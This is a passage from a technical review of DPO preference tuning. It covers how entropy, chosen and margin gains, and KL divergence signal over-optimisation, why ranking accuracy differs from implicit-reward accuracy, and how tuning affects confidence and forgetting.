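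In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy usually rose at first and often began to fall when win probability peaked. For example, with the 35B model and the private dataset, one setting of each method showed a clear drop in entropy after about 500 steps, along with a decline in win probability.

The hinge loss was an exception, because with it entropy kept rising while answers got worse. The total probability of the ten most probable tokens fell instead, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to appear and may cause a model to switch languages in the middle of an answer. Shi and colleagues treat this fall as a second warning sign. It probably matters only at certain positions, because they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together covered 75 per cent of the probability. A token outside the top ten could therefore appear only where the top ten held less than 75 per cent.

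A fall in entropy is not always permanent. In some runs of the 7B model on the private dataset, entropy later began to rise again and win probability improved with it, so stopping at the first dip would have been premature. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold, but they don't test this rule. The right threshold would also depend on the task, because some requests, such as one for a random number, call for a broad spread of probabilities. Comparing entropy with its earlier values in the same run is safer than adopting a threshold from another model.

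### Choosing a checkpoint by the chosen gain

The customer-service experiment in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* led to a different rule, which is to keep a checkpoint only if its chosen gain is positive. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to call functions that look up or change customer records. Its 161 preference pairs came from its own attempts at the tasks. Each pair contrasts an action from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt at the same task, at the point where the two attempts diverge.

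The 16 DPO configurations differed in β, learning rate and number of steps. The study gives detailed figures for three of them:

| Steps | Learning rate | β | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Best overall score |
| 150 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Banking score collapsed |
| 150 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.15 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Severe forgetting in airline and retail tasks |

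The first two configurations differ only in the number of steps, so they come closest to showing the effect of training too long. With eight pairs per step, 100 steps are about five passes through the data and 150 steps are more than seven. The extra 50 steps widened the margin but turned the chosen reward negative. The third configuration had the largest margin and the highest accuracy, so a developer who relied on either measure would have picked a badly damaged model.

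These three rows don't show that zero is a special threshold. The margin rises as the chosen reward falls, so choosing the smallest margin would have identified the same checkpoint. The winning value of +0.03 is also very close to zero. The claim that a positive chosen gain is the best indicator is based on all 16 configurations, but the paper doesn't give the figures for the other 13.

DPO raised the average score only slightly, from 0.338 to 0.355, and the scores have no error bars. The same 375 tasks were used to generate the training experience, compare the configurations and compute the final score. Picking the best of 16 configurations on those tasks probably makes it look somewhat better than it would on new tasks.

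The gains could easily fail to show a mismatch between the prompts used in training and in deployment. In an earlier version of the system, the preference pairs lacked the planning instructions that the agent received in use, and its score fell from 0.349 to 0.296 after training on those pairs. Gains computed on them would reflect the model's behaviour under a prompt it no longer received. Held-out pairs should therefore use the same prompt format as the deployed system.

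### Choosing a checkpoint by the margin

In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) selected the DPO checkpoint with the largest margin. They were studying whether preference tuning should come before or after distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Their SmolLM2 models had at most 360 million trainable parameters.

In each of this experiment's 2,000 rounds, the policy generated 64 new pairs of responses, another model's probabilities determined which response in each pair was better, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. The margin grew for a while and then fell sharply. By then the policy was writing nearly the same sentence every time, so the chosen and rejected responses were almost identical. Accuracy collapsed for the same reason.

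With fixed pairs, the two responses stay different whatever the policy learns, and the margin can keep growing as quality declines. With new pairs, a fall in the margin can be a sign that the policy has lost its variety. Stopping when the margin is largest may therefore be sensible with new pairs but not with fixed ones.

The chosen reward also means something different when the policy writes both responses, because the average of their log-ratios then estimates KL(policy, reference). Cha and Cho's chosen and rejected rewards both rose during training, as one would expect when the policy moves away from the reference, so a positive chosen gain would not have predicted the collapse.

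Cha and Cho don't report how the selected DPO checkpoint compares with its neighbours on an independent measure of quality, so their experiment shows why the margin might work but doesn't test it as a rule for choosing a checkpoint. For reinforcement learning, they used a similar check, stopping before the standard deviation of rewards across responses fell sharply, because the average reward could keep rising after the model had begun to repeat itself.

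### Do these results conflict?

Keeping only checkpoints with a positive chosen gain would exclude the best summarisation models in the 2024 scaling study, whose win rate peaked at a negative chosen gain. It would also exclude many of the checkpoints at which the Command R models improved, because the likelihood of chosen responses was falling during those DPO and IPO runs.

A plausible explanation is that the tasks differ in how many responses are acceptable. To cancel a booking, an agent has to call the right function with the right reservation number, and few other actions will do. If only one action is acceptable, its probability is the agent's chance of getting that step right, and small losses add up over a task. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95 per cent of the time completes about 60 per cent of its tasks. A chosen gain of −0.05 at every step would lower the chance per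 step to about 90 per cent and the completion rate to about 36 per cent. But one of Shi and colleagues' prompts asks for a short description of a house for sale. Thousands of descriptions would be equally good, so the model can become less likely to write a particular one without getting worse.

The likelihood study's results on factual questions also fit this explanation, because those questions have few correct answers and models with higher likelihoods did better on them. But the study measured likelihoods on UltraFeedback responses, not on answers to those questions. The models with higher likelihoods may have done better because they changed less and so forgot less.

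Some of the tool-calling results fit less well. On airline tasks, DPO raised the average score from 0.667 to 0.713, but the share of attempts in which every action was correct stayed at 46 per cent, so more accurate tool calls can't be the whole reason for the improvement.

The studies also differ in their data. The tool-calling model trained repeatedly on 161 pairs of its own actions, whereas the Command R models trained on tens of thousands of pairs, using each at most once. Any of these differences could affect how the chosen gain relates to quality. Separating their effects would require training one model on both kinds of task with comparable data. For now, a negative chosen gain is more concerning when a task has few correct answers, but the evidence doesn't justify a fixed threshold even for those tasks.

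### Log-probability gaps as a signal for automatic tuning

Some training methods use log-probabilities to adjust their own settings for each pair. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined one such signal, the policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response. Unlike the margin gain, this gap doesn't involve a reference model. They measured it for the base models Mistral-7B and Llama-8B on a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The values clustered near zero, and the distributions for preferred and non-preferred responses overlapped substantially and varied in shape between models. Liao and colleagues conclude that the gap is too weak and noisy to adjust the settings reliably.

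They use Bayes' rule to show what the gap contains:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi(x \mid y_c)}{\pi(x \mid y_r)} + \log \frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi(y_r)}$$

The first term on the right compares how well the two responses match the prompt, and the second compares how common they are regardless of the prompt. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" may therefore receive a high probability even though it contains little information. Liao and colleagues propose removing the second term and using the first to adjust training.

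Subtracting the reference model's gap also removes most of the second term if both models assign similar probabilities to common phrases, so the margin gain should be a cleaner signal than the policy's own gap. But the two models are most alike at the start of training, and the cancellation becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference model, which is when a developer most needs it to detect over-optimisation.

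Liao and colleagues also found that models can differ greatly in quality even when their usual curves look similar. They trained Mistral-7B with different settings of DPO and of SimPO, a variant that doesn't use a reference model. The training curves and the results on held-out preference data looked similar, but scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, varied sharply. For DPO, β = 0.01 worked relatively well. The other values did much worse, and some produced models that scored lower than the model before preference tuning.

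### Does drift cause the decline?

The rise and fall of quality with KL doesn't prove that distance causes the decline, since distance normally grows with training time. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, propose a mechanism by which it could. When β times the margin gain M is small, the DPO loss on a pair is approximately

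$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta M}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 M^2}{8}$$

The middle term rewards a wider margin, and the last term penalises a large one. If the responses are sampled from the current policy, the gradient of the last term, averaged over pairs, is proportional to the gradient of KL(policy, reference), so DPO has a built-in KL penalty in that case.

But preference data is usually fixed in advance. If the reference model wrote the responses and the policy has since moved away, the squared term mostly limits changes on responses that the reference model would write. It can even push probability towards responses outside the data. In a calculation by Nguyen and colleagues with four possible actions, the gradient of the squared term pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient of KL when β was high. At low β, which lets the policy move further, the agreement between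 the two gradients fell quickly and sometimes became negative.

The approximation also overstates how strongly DPO limits the margin. At β = 0.1, the approximate loss is lowest at a margin gain of 20 and rises beyond that, while the true loss keeps falling.

Nguyen and colleagues try to restore the penalty by importance sampling, which reweights old data to resemble data from the current policy. Each pair receives the weight

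$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} = \exp(G_c + G_r)$$

The chosen and rejected gains are therefore enough to calculate the weight. If they are −2 and −3, the weight is 0.007 and the pair has almost no further influence. Very large weights would make training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues describe a maximum value, although their printed formula sets a minimum. They report that the method reduces over-optimisation, especially at low β, and outperforms other methods designed to address the problem.

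This result is consistent with drift as a cause, but part of the benefit may come simply from moving the policy less, as with the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments. As both responses in a pair become improbable, the pair's weight shrinks and training on it practically stops. Comparing methods at the same KL, instead of after the same number of steps, would help to distinguish the two explanations. The weights also depend on the assumption that the reference model wrote the responses, which is untrue of many public datasets.

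Another approach is to update the reference model during training, so that it restrains the policy's recent movement instead of its total movement. Methods that limit each update in this way are called trust-region methods. Updating the reference doesn't keep the policy near its starting point. Suppose each stage of training finds the exact optimum for the same reward r, and its result becomes the next reference model. After K stages the policy is

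$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(K\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where π_ref is the original reference. This is the same policy that a single stage would reach with β divided by K. Five stages at β = 0.5, for example, end in the same place as one stage at β = 0.1.

The route a model takes during tuning may matter as well as its total distance from the start. If only distance mattered, updating the reference would bring no benefit at the same final KL. Gao and colleagues used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, which has a built-in limit on moving away from a recent version of the policy. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty on distance from the starting model, and they could not explain why. Cha and Cho similarly note that using a tuned model as the next reference has produced better final models, but that the experiments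 do not isolate the reason.

### Reading a training run

In a hypothetical DPO run on open-ended questions with β = 0.1, the developer scores the same held-out pairs at every checkpoint, samples new responses to estimate KL, and compares the policy's answers with the reference model's on 500 prompts. Neutral perplexity is the policy's perplexity on encyclopedia text divided by the reference model's.

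| Step | Chosen gain | Rejected gain | Margin gain | Neutral perplexity | Top-10 entropy | KL | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0 | 50% |
| 200 | −4 | −10 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 3 | 58% |
| 400 | −10 | −24 | 14 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 8 | 62% |
| 600 | −22 | −48 | 26 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 19 | 60% |
| 800 | −48 | −92 | 44 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 41 | 51% |

The first curves to plot are the chosen and rejected gains, separately. Neutral perplexity, entropy, KL and the win rate complete the plot.

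At step 200 the chosen gain is already negative, but the win rate has risen by 8 points, so the developer has no reason to stop. At step 400 the chosen gain is even lower, but entropy and the win rate have kept rising.

By step 600, entropy has begun to fall and the margin gain has nearly doubled. The win rate is 2 points lower, but with 500 comparisons each estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference could be chance. Before deciding, the developer should collect more judgments and compare answers to the same prompts from steps 400 and 600, looking for repeated phrases and a loss of variety.

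By step 800, entropy is below its initial value, neutral perplexity has risen by 11 per cent, and the policy's answers are no better than the reference model's. This is a clear case for stopping, and the developer should return to the checkpoint from step 400. If the developer had looked only for the largest margin gain, they would have picked step 800. If they had required a positive chosen gain, they would have rejected every checkpoint after the start.

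If entropy keeps rising but the ten most probable tokens lose much of their total probability, the developer should check the output for stray words and changes of language. If the policy generates its own training pairs and their margin suddenly falls, the responses may have become nearly identical. For tool calls and other tasks with few correct answers, a chosen gain that turns negative is a reason to run the full task test before continuing.

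The best of several checkpoints may have scored highest partly by chance, so the developer should compare it with the reference model again on prompts that were not used to select it.

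## Do larger gains go with higher accuracy?

The accuracy of a preference-tuned model can mean three things. Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin gain, and this is normally the figure in a DPO training log. Task accuracy is the share of benchmark questions the model answers correctly.

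Before training, the policy's margin gain is zero on every pair. Its implicit-reward accuracy is therefore 0 per cent if ties count as wrong and 50 per cent if they count as half right, regardless of the reference model's abilities. A rise to 77 per cent shows that the policy has learned something about the labels, but it isn't an improvement on any ability of the reference. A developer can calculate a gain in accuracy only for ranking accuracy and task accuracy, because the reference has its own score on both.

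A larger average margin gain doesn't even guarantee higher implicit-reward accuracy. If one pair has a margin gain of +100 and nine others have −1 each, the average is +9.1 but the accuracy is 10 per cent.

### A positive margin gain with the wrong ranking

Suppose β = 0.1 and the two models give a pair of responses these log-probabilities:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
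| Reference model | −50 | −40 | −10 |
| Policy | −52 | −47 | −5 |
| Gain | −2 | −7 | +5 |

The margin gain is +5, so the pair counts as correct by implicit reward. The loss on the pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474, which would look like progress in a training log. But the policy still makes the rejected response about 150 times as probable as the chosen one, and the chosen response is less probable than before training.

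Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove how far the loss must fall before the ranking changes. Let c be the reference model's log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

Here c is 10, so the loss has to fall to 0.313, which requires a margin gain of 10. The table gives the threshold for other errors. It also shows how strongly training pushes on the pair when the ranking changes, as a percentage of the strength at the start.

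| Reference's error c | Loss needed, β = 0.1 | Remaining push, β = 0.1 | Loss needed, β = 0.01 | Remaining push, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | 95% | 0.688 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 54% | 0.644 | 95% |
| 30 | 0.049 | 9% | 0.554 | 85% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 1% | 0.474 | 76% |

At β = 0.1, an error of 50 log units is practically impossible to correct, because the training push almost vanishes long before the policy gets the ranking right. For the same error at β = 0.01, about three-quarters of the initial push remains when the policy reaches the correct ranking.

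The two accuracies can also disagree in the other direction. If the chosen response's log-probability is 20 units higher than the rejected one's under the reference model but only 15 units higher under the policy, the margin gain is −5. The pair counts as wrong by implicit reward, even though the policy ranks the two responses correctly.

### How many pairs do real models rank correctly?

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for a range of open models on common preference datasets. Most of the preference-tuned models scored below 60 per cent. To find out how much of this the training objective itself explains, they worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a proportion α of raters prefers the chosen response, the ideal policy for both DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback satisfies

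$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

In the example, if 60 per cent of raters prefer the chosen response, perfect training at β = 0.1 would add about 4 log units to its margin, leaving the rejected response ahead by 6. A 75 per cent majority would add 11, just enough to put the chosen response ahead. The objective balances the raters' preferences against staying close to the reference, so some pairs would still be ranked wrongly even if training met it perfectly.

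Chen and colleagues call the difference between a model's actual ranking accuracy and this ideal the alignment gap. They calculated it on the validation data of AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset that records how the raters' votes split. The ideal depends on β, so the table gives the median over a range of β values.

| Model | Total log-probability: actual | Ideal | Log-probability per token: actual | Ideal |
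|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points. Ranking by total log-probability is less accurate than chance, probably because chosen responses tend to be longer and so have lower totals. Dividing by length removes most of this disadvantage, but the models still do only slightly better than chance. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no clear way to sample from length-normalised probabilities, so the per-token ranking may be only weakly related to what a model writes.

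The ideal figures are probably too high. If every rater agrees, the formula gives an infinite margin, so Chen and colleagues replace α = 1 with a value slightly below 1. But unanimity among a few raters doesn't mean nearly everyone would agree. With more raters, some of these pairs would have smaller majorities, and the ideal policy might rank them wrongly too.

Reference models rarely rank responses well to begin with. The alignment-gap study fine-tuned several models on the chosen responses and found no significant rise in ranking accuracy, which is expected because this training never compares the two responses. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* tested three reference models. The best was the one mentioned earlier, which ranked about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs wrongly, and the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model did worse.

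### Why training corrects so few rankings

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with DPO on a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs to see how many rankings the training corrected. In the Pythia run, the one described in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from wider margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

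*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls the cause "premature satisfaction". In its example, β is 1, the reference favours the rejected response by 3 log units, and the policy favours it by 1. The factor σ(−β × margin gain), which scales the training update, has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, although the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. With the more usual β = 0.1, the factor would be 0.45. The problem is therefore serious only when β times the reference's error is large, as in the lower rows of the threshold table. Long responses are more likely to produce errors of that size, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that hard-to-learn pairs were much longer than easy ones.

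Cho, a co-author of the ranking study, gives another explanation in the blog post *Continued musing on DPO*. He replaces the DPO loss with a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the policy meets a target, and gives the reference model's term its own weight, γ. When the reference ranks a pair wrongly, the policy meets the target by doing no worse than the reference, so it never has to correct the ranking. Cho concludes that DPO learns mainly from pairs the reference already ranks correctly.

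This conclusion is too strong for ordinary DPO. It follows when γ is much larger than β, but DPO sets the two equal. Every pair then starts with the same loss, 0.693, and the same gradient weight, β/2, whether or not the reference model ranks it correctly. The wrongly ranked pairs just need a larger change in log-probabilities to become correctly ranked.

### Does DPO's equivalence to RLHF depend on the reference?

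Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a larger conclusion from similar arithmetic. Write δ for a model's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and Δr for the true difference between the two rewards. The policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective has

$$\delta^* = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

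so it ranks the pair correctly only if

$$\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} > -\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

In the worked example, δ_ref is −10 and β is 0.1, so Δr has to exceed 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, at least 73 per cent of judges would then prefer the chosen response.

According to their main theorem, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback have equivalent objectives if and only if this inequality holds for every pair in the dataset. They argue that otherwise reinforcement learning produces a compromise that may rank the pair wrongly, while DPO keeps increasing the policy's advantage over the reference. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that improve on the reference but still favour the rejected response. The policy in the worked example is in this space, since its δ of −5 is above −10 but below zero.

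The inequality shows when the ideal policy ranks a pair correctly, but it probably doesn't determine whether the two methods are equivalent. DPO's derivation requires only that the ideal policy favour the chosen response more than the reference does, which is true whenever Δr is positive, even if the ideal policy ranks the pair incorrectly. If the data contained exact preference probabilities and the policy could represent any distribution, minimising the DPO loss would lead to δ* even where δ* is negative. The formula for ideal ranking accuracy is the same result, since log(α/(1 − α)) equals Δr under the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues derive this formula for both methods.

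The endless increase that Yang and colleagues describe occurs because each pair has only one judgment, and it affects correctly ranked pairs too. Their inequality is still useful for testing a reference model, because it can be used to identify the pairs that even perfect training would leave in the wrong order.

### What a low loss guarantees

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* asks what a low DPO loss guarantees. Its "contextual preference accuracy" is implicit-reward accuracy with half credit for ties, measured over the whole population of prompts, responses and judgments instead of a finite dataset. The paper applies a standard result about logistic loss to this accuracy:

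$$P^* - P \le \sqrt{2\,(L - L^*)}$$

P is the accuracy, L is the average loss, and the starred values are the best that any predictor could achieve. Bringing the loss close to its minimum therefore brings implicit-reward accuracy close to its maximum, but the guarantee is loose. If the loss is 0.01 above its minimum, accuracy could be up to 14 percentage points below the best possible. To guarantee a shortfall of at most one point, the loss would have to be within 0.00005 of its minimum.

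The highest achievable implicit-reward accuracy is usually below 100 per cent because judges disagree. If 70 per cent of judges side with the majority on every pair, no predictor can be expected to match more than 70 per cent of new individual judgments. A higher accuracy on the training data would mean that the policy had memorised some of the minority verdicts.

DPO may be unable to reach the minimum loss, however large the model is, because it gives each response a single score and compares responses by subtracting their scores. If 73 per cent of judges prefer A to B and 73 per cent prefer B to C, the log-odds are 1 in each case. Scores that match these probabilities imply log-odds of 2 for A over C, or 88 per cent. If only 60 per cent of judges prefer A to C, no set of scores can match all three probabilities. The scores can still rank every pair correctly, so accuracy need not fall.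 If most judges preferred C to A, the preferences would form a cycle, and any set of scores would get at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

None of this extends to ranking accuracy, and the paper doesn't treat its accuracy measure as evidence of better answers.

### Lower β, better rankings and worse answers

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) measured both kinds of accuracy in the same runs in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter supervised fine-tuned models, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B, on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The quality score comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with its own. The score is corrected for length, and higher is better.

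| β | Mistral: implicit-reward accuracy | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Mistral: quality | Tulu: implicit-reward accuracy | Tulu: ranking accuracy | Tulu: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50.0% | 43.5% | 7.57 | 50.0% | 43.9% | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 | 77.3% | 46.2% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.29 | 77.8% | 48.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 | 76.6% | 53.6% | 10.46 |
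| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 | 75.8% | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 | 75.0% | 68.0% | Degenerate |

At β = 0.1, Tulu's implicit-reward accuracy was 77.3 per cent and its ranking accuracy 46.2 per cent. So at least 31 per cent of the validation pairs had a positive margin gain but were still ranked wrongly, as in the worked example. Ranking accuracy was only 2.3 points higher than the reference model's.

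Lowering β raised ranking accuracy in both models, as expected from the loss thresholds above. Tulu's implicit-reward accuracy fell slightly over most of the same range, so a developer who tuned β by this logged metric would have missed the rise in ranking accuracy.

Answer quality rose and then fell, peaking at β = 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu, although with 804 prompts a difference of about one point could be due to chance. At β = 0.005, both models had their highest ranking accuracy, but Mistral's answers were much worse than at 0.01 and Tulu's output had broken down.

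To find the reason, Liu and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of individual tokens with those under the reference model. With a smaller β, more tokens differed greatly. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token's log-probability fell the most, and the models with low β generally wrote longer answers. Some tokens' log-probabilities fell by an average of 10, making them about 22,000 times less probable. A penalty on the whole response doesn't prevent such extreme changes to single tokens.

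Chen and colleagues saw the same rise and fall within a single training run. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses to training prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the policy moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate declined, even though test loss was still falling. They measured distance by the change in the model's weights, not KL, so their turning point can't be compared with the KL values at which quality peaked in the over-optimisation studies.

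They also varied the weight of the reference model's term in the loss from 0 to 2, and the two measures moved together more closely at larger weights. They interpret this to mean that a policy far from the reference may separate the given pairs well but lose the general writing ability it acquired in pre-training. Ranking two existing responses is a classification problem, and a model can become good at it without writing better answers.

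### Using a stronger reference model

The reference model can differ from the model that training starts from. Liu and colleagues replaced it with one of two stronger models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 or Llama-3-70B-Instruct. With the stronger Mistral as the reference, the Mistral policy's best quality score rose from 16.25 to 20.25. The Tulu policy's best score rose only from 10.46 to 11.17 with Llama 3, and with the stronger Mistral it was 7.85, lower than before preference tuning. They suggest that the reference has to be similar to the policy, for example in its architecture or pre-training data. This is plausible but not well tested, since they used only two policies and two references.

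Under this arrangement, the policy and the reference differ before training begins, so the margin gain is not zero at the start and implicit-reward accuracy may already be far from 50 per cent. The logged gains then mix the effect of training with the original difference between the models. To separate the two, the developer has to score the same pairs with the starting model. Llama 3 and Tulu also divide text into different tokens, so their log-probabilities can be compared over a whole response but not token by token.

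### Task accuracy

The DPO loss depends on whether answers are correct only if the preference pairs contrast correct and incorrect solutions. Even then, the evidence that larger gains go with better task results is mixed. In Yan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a higher chosen gain went with a smaller share of full marks across all four runs of the 13-billion-parameter Baichuan model, while the 33-billion-parameter model showed no clear pattern. Each run used different data, so the gain may not have caused the difference. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on factual questions, by contrast, models that gave chosen responses a higher likelihood tended to answer better.

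Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, examined a different effect, the possibility that tuning may make a model more confident in its wrong answers to factual questions. They used 22,267 questions from the PopQA and TriviaQA collections. For each answer they calculated the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, which is 1 divided by the answer's perplexity under the model that wrote it. They classed a wrong answer as a high-confidence error if this mean was at least 0.95, equivalent to a perplexity of about 1.05 or less.

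In each of five model families, the instruction-tuned version made 10 to 35 times as many high-confidence errors as the base model. For Mistral-7B, the number rose from 97 to 1,366. After tuning, a model's low perplexity on its own answer is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. In the main comparison, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3 to 41.6 per cent, and accuracy falls similarly in the other four families. But in the paper's breakdown by dataset, the same model's accuracy rises from 28.5 to 38.2 per cent on PopQA and from 45.1 to 59.6 per cent on TriviaQA. Different prompts might explain the conflict. High-confidence errors increase in both sets of figures, so that finding is more secure.

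Prompts also explain more of the overconfidence than Huang and colleagues suggest. They attribute most of the increase over the base model to the changed weights, because it persisted when they removed the chat template. In Mistral-7B, removing the template cut high-confidence errors from 1,630 to 864. The base model made 63, so about half of the increase remained. In Llama-3-8B, these errors fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the base model, so only about 15 per cent of the increase remained.

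Comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models mix the effects of several kinds of training. To separate these effects, Huang and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published every stage. The final stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

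| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 96% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 92% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 88% |
| Verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 87% |

DPO more than doubled the number of high-confidence errors, but the number of high-confidence correct answers also rose by more than half. Most of the extra errors therefore appeared because the model was confident more often. The share of its confident answers that were correct fell from 92 to 88 per cent, a much smaller change than you would expect from the error counts alone.

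### Ten passes of DPO

The most direct evidence on DPO and task accuracy comes from an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for ten passes over the preference data. The first-token margin in the table is the difference between the scores of the two most probable tokens at the start of an answer. It differs from the margin gain, which compares two complete responses and two models.

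| Passes | Accuracy | High-confidence errors | First-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 3.61 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 3.92 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 4.12 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 4.38 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 4.51 |

Accuracy was highest after the first pass, but still no higher than before DPO (47.6 per cent, inferred from the breakdown by dataset). By the tenth pass, accuracy had fallen by 4.7 points, although high-confidence errors were below their peak. Another table in the paper lists up to about 190 more high-confidence errors after the third and fifth passes, so the intermediate counts are approximate.

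The margin gain normally keeps growing when a model trains repeatedly on the same pairs. If it did so here, larger margin gains went with lower factual accuracy. However, the preference data contained only 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and few developers would train on such a small set ten times. DPO lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 62.7 to 61.8 per cent, a small but statistically significant fall.

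Huang and colleagues prove that the DPO loss always pushes the margin gain higher, and they argue that this makes a model overconfident on facts it never learned. The proof is sound, but the margin gain can grow because the rejected response becomes less probable, without the model becoming more certain of what it writes. Experiments did show an increase in certainty, but the result varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, DPO produced no runaway growth in the first-token margin.

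### Forgetting and KL divergence

Training a model on a new task can also make it less accurate on unrelated tasks, which researchers call forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. They trained dozens of models from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks.

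At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(reference, policy), measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic curve in this KL explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models, regardless of the training method. None of the other candidates tested, including changes in the weights, predicted forgetting consistently.

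Perplexity gain on answers that the reference model wrote reflects the same KL, so it may be a sign of forgetting. For answers of 100 tokens, a KL of 5 corresponds to a perplexity rise of about 5 per cent.

Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small test in which they could train networks to completion. A network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and it could answer with any digit of the same parity, so "8" was correct for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned earlier. KL explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

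The design shows why accuracy on a new task is a poor measure of how far a model has moved. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network initially assigns probability 0.5 to "4", 0.1 to each of the other four even labels, and 0.1 to the odd labels combined. One policy removes the odd labels and rescales the rest, while another always answers "8". Both are always correct, but KL(policy, reference) is 0.11 for the first and 2.3 for the second. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a network on the distribution of correct labels closest in KL to its original predictions, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that forgetting depends more on the distribution a model learns than on the algorithm used to train it.

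### How far the forgetting results apply to DPO

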